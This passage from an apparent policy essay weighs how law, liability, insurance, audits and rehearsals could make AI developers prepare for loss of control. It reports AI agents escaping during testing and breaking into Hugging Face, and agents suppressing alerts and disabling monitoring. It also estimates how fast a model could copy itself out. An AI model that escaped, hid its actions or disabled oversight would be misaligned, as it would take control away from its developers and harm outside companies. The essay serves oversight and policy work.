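| UK reverse stress tests | The firm's board or senior management | None, since the firm defines its own failure | The regulator can require specific measures | Not required |
| US living wills | The bank | None, but the plan must be credible | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC, acting together | Voluntary data-room test proposed in 2026 |
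| Asteroid survey | NASA's planetary defense office since 2016 | 90% of asteroids above a set size by a set date | No regulator, but Congress controls the money | DART in 2022 |
| 2022 Act | Homeland Security and FEMA | None | No regulator | Exercise required, result not shown |

None of the four measures has every feature, but the two with the clearest results, living wills and the asteroid survey, each had at least one strong way to expose a bad plan. Regulators judged the living wills and could restrict a bank whose plan fell short. The asteroid survey had no regulator, but its numerical target made failure obvious to Congress and NASA's inspector general. Reverse stress tests lack a shared target, so a bank can complete one properly and still decide that the risk it found is acceptable.

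The asteroid survey also had an unusually easy political path. No industry loses money when asteroids are found, and NASA's astronomers were glad to have the telescopes. By contrast, a bank that reduces its property lending or holds more capital gives up profit, so it has a reason to argue for weaker rules. Congress and the regulators cut back planning requirements for American banks in 2018 and proposed doing so again in 2026, and both times many banks stood to save money. Even without opponents, NASA missed its 2020 target by a wide margin because the money came late.

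## What would make AI developers plan for loss of control?

AI developers might neglect loss of control for several reasons. Unlike NASA when it looks for asteroids, they have competitors that can gain ground while they prepare. They also can't lose more than they own, they set their own thresholds, and their published plans contain little about what happens after a model escapes. These causes call for different measures. A legal duty to assess loss of control keeps the danger in a company's documents, but doesn't make it more expensive to ignore. Liability could do that, but it wouldn't settle who shuts down copies of a model on other people's computers. Companies and governments would have to work that out together beforehand.

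### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society. They can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 and must show compliance another way.

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must always assess loss of control (which the code defines broadly), weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company therefore can't drop loss of control from its list by rating it unlikely. It must keep adding safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the two resulting documents as a framework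 much like existing safety frameworks and a report applying it to each model.

The code's weak point is that each company decides in advance how much risk is "acceptable". Two developers could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed it.

The European Commission's AI Office can challenge such a claim. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, and one set of questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI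 Act*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). These requests and that warning are the only known enforcement so far.

The EU also has trouble finding out what has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI began treating the hack as a security incident on July 5 and announced it on July 21. But the deadline may not have applied, because the main model was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

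### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they respond to serious incidents and manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. These requirements cover the danger that Anthropic describes most specifically in its prospectus.

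The law covers catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The incidents it lists include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Under California's AI safety law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to defeat monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover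 the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law could therefore miss small escapes that might help a company or government learn to prevent a larger one.

The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The EU could fine a company with $40 billion in revenue up to $1.2 billion, but even that is less than the $3 billion cost of the six-month delay in the earlier example.

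Making promises enforceable can also give developers a reason to remove ambitious ones, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. The timing doesn't show that the law was the cause, and Anthropic gave a different reason. But any law that holds companies to standards they write themselves has this weakness. SB 53 does at least require developers to publish and justify a material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

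### The case against OpenAI

California has since turned to broader laws. On November 16 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has been open about its response (Boone, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

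Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $5 billion if it instead counted a million misled users. Bonta's other requests may matter more. They ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits the company made from the alleged violations. A court order could bear directly on the third of the four tests, because it could force OpenAI to change a decision or a budget. The court has not yet ruled on any of these requests.

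### Audits and federal bills

Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers when SB 315 was signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors check whether a company has followed its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). They could catch a developer that promised to monitor every training run and then didn't, but they would find nothing wrong with one that had never made the promise. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins).

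The White House is moving faster than Illinois. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. It also compares three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

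| Measure | Status on December 4, 2026 | Main requirement | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Enforceable since August | Assess loss of control for every covered model | The developer decides how much risk is acceptable |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | Escapes that injure nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual outside audit | Whether the company's own standards are any good |
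| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations of advanced models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before release | What happens in research before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the causes of neglect. Evaluators working inside a company could see a model before release, the stage at which the 2026 escapes happened. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits would bind every American developer, so no company could say that its domestic rivals would go ahead if it slowed down. But the draft has only one Republican backer.

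Developers are trying to influence the rules they will face. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Banks likewise had reasons to argue for weaker rules on living wills.

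### Making near misses expensive

None of these fines comes close to the harm that a severe loss of control could do, and no court could collect damages afterward, because the company would be bankrupt and the courts might no longer be working. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. The company would then have to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still had the money.

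Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 10% chance each year that its model breaks into another company and does $20 million of damage. It also has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The developer is liable for both, but it can pay only $10 billion, so a catastrophe would leave $990 billion of harm uncompensated. The expected uncompensated harm is $99 million a year. Since a break-in happens on average once every ten years, a court would have to add $990 million to the damages for each one to make the developer pay for that expected harm.

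| | Chance per year | Harm | Developer pays now | Developer pays under Weil's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 10% | $20 million | $20 million | $1.01 billion |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly total | | $102 million | $3 million | $102 million |

Now suppose better isolation of the model would halve both risks and cost $20 million a year. It would prevent $51 million of expected harm, but under ordinary liability the developer would save only $1.5 million and would refuse to buy it. With the punitive damages, the developer would save $51 million and would buy it.

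The example assumes that the same precaution prevents both events, which won't always be true. A developer might stop its models from attacking companies that are likely to sue without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore concentrate punitive damages on cases where the precautions that could have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. A break-in by escaped agents fits this description much better than a chatbot's libel does.

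Someone would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If a jury thought it was 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the added damages would be $9.9 billion, and a single break-in would cost the developer almost everything it owns. There is no established way to choose between these figures. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be lawful, and the award in the example is nearly 50 times the actual damages.

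Finally, a developer that could lose $1 billion over a near miss would have a strong reason not to look for one. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing its test runs, but under Weil's proposal, its lawyers might have advised against that review. Heavy damages would therefore need to come with a duty to monitor and report, and probably with lower damages for companies that report their own near misses.

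Legislators have been reluctant to impose liability on AI developers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost its liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. In a markup of OpenAI's blueprint for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) writes that liability for severe harms would give the other duties consequences. But liability appears in the blueprint as a single principle, which nobody has yet turned into a standard that a court could apply.

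### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so they couldn't escape damages by going bankrupt. In Texas, an insurance requirement made small oil drillers safer because insurers could charge careless ones more. AI insurers have much less information for setting premiums, although a full record of near misses would help.

Many insurers are instead moving to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the virus exclusion in 2006, has written optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers have been able to use them since January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer their own AI exclusions.

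Munich Re insures businesses against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and the start-up Armilla began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies suit failures like a chatbot giving customers wrong answers. A model used by thousands of companies is harder to insure because it could fail them all on the same day, and pandemics have been hard to insure for the same reason. A government could require developers to insure the first few billion dollars of harm, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them, but the public would still bear any losses above that amount.

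### Rehearsing an escape

Liability and insurance give a company reasons to prevent a disaster, but Gruetzemacher points out that very little work addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. It recommends that developers set out who must be told as an incident grows, and test this in regular exercises.

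The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by levels that could serve as thresholds. At level 3, several AI products in use show the same worrying pattern. Level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures have stopped working. The scale relies heavily on incidents with products that customers use. But the escapes of 2026 happened in research and testing, so a government that waited for incidents "in production" might have responded late.

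A threshold is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. Chatham House (2026) proposes giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. The conditions for using that role and the methods of shutting down models would be agreed in advance. This would give the institutes the kind of authority HHS lacked in the Crimson Contagion exercise.

Governments have started to practice for AI emergencies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council.

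Like Exercise Cygnus, these sessions can show officials which decisions they are unready to make, but not how long it takes to find a copied model and switch it off, because that depends on developers and cloud companies. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, included AI companies in two tabletop exercises in 2024, but those dealt with cybersecurity incidents rather than a model's escape. The public record does not show a joint rehearsal of an escape in 2025 or 2026.

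### A reverse stress test for a developer

Regulators could also require developers to assume they have failed and work out what could have caused it, as British banks must. A developer's managers might assume, for example, that a complete copy of its best model is running on computers it doesn't control.

Suppose the model takes up 2 terabytes. If OpenAI's new halt system took about 49 minutes to stop an incident like September's, a model could escape in that time over any connection faster than about 680 megabytes a second. In September the response took nearly three hours, so about 200 megabytes a second would have been enough. A developer that capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabytes a second would have more than five hours to stop the model.

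The managers would next have to assume that the alarm never sounds, which is realistic. According to Boone, the California complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the alarm doesn't sound, a traffic cap only delays the escape, and the developer needs another way to notice it, such as a traffic meter that another team runs on equipment the model can't reach.

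Last, the managers would assume the copy is already out. They would have to name the cloud companies they would call, say what those companies had agreed to do, and explain what would happen if one refused. Like the banks in the European Central Bank's test, they could not count on help that nobody had promised.

There is little evidence that reverse stress tests changed what banks do, so a regulator would also need the power to reject a developer's answers, as American regulators rejected Wells Fargo's living will.

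### The public and the staff

Outsiders can't press a company to fix problems they don't know about. The public can't get SB 53 incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymous. Some secrecy is sensible because a report could reveal how to defeat a safeguard, but a company could publish the number of incidents without that danger. If California's figures are right, about two-thirds of OpenAI's incidents were missing from its public account.

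A count like this would belong in the Public Risk Statement that Chakravorti proposes. Chakravorti also wants companies to report how far people are losing skills because they rely on AI. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. Skill loss matters for loss of control too, because engineers who no longer write much code may be worse at spotting sabotage in what Claude writes. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would give some force to a Public Risk Statement that covered such risk. Publishing one would still be voluntary and would not change what a developer loses in a catastrophe.

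Employees often know about a problem before any regulator does. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

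The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow scope to late amendments. Jacob Coxon, who researched pre-training, might not have qualified, although another state law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. The EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI developers.

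How well any of this works is uncertain. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom believed it was "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". That employee's belief doesn't prove the reason, but colleagues who share it will be less willing to speak up, even where the law allows them to.

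### The case against mandates

Developers could meet many of these duties with paperwork alone, as banks did with stress tests and oil companies with spill plans. An annual audit against a company's own framework could easily become paperwork too. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for measurements, such as how long a developer takes to stop a model in an unannounced drill. But developers might then prepare for the drill and neglect the kinds of escape it doesn't test.

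Another objection is that it is too early to write good rules. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that lawmakers are acting without a shared understanding of what loss of control means. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", and favors a competitive market of independent verifiers (quoted by Capitol Releases). But verifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to check, government assessors could be faster and more independent if their agency had enough staff.

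SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was outdated within a year. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and ten months later the definition didn't cover the Hugging Face hack. From 2027, the state must review some of the law's definitions every year, including which models and companies it covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident. This is a good reason to make rules easy to revise, but a weaker reason to delay them, because the definition covered too little.

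*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they may favor a light law. But the argument is sound for any duty that produces information with little effort. It wouldn't justify delaying containment, since an irreversible loss of control would leave no chance to use what people had learned.

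The most influential objection in Washington is that strict rules would help rivals abroad. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI out of concern that it would slow development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The objection is stronger against some measures than others. Reporting an incident or protecting an employee barely slows a developer. Monitoring that uses 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored slows it more, and a mandatory pause could make a company lose its lead.

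The AI Act covers any developer that offers its models in Europe, wherever it is based, but it doesn't cover a model that a foreign company builds and uses only in its own country. Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The guide doesn't prove that anyone has rehearsed a response, and China could still race ahead with more capable models. But the argument about rivals is weakest for emergency planning. If a model copied itself onto servers in another country, the government there would have its own reasons to want it switched off, and a contact agreed in advance would save both sides time.
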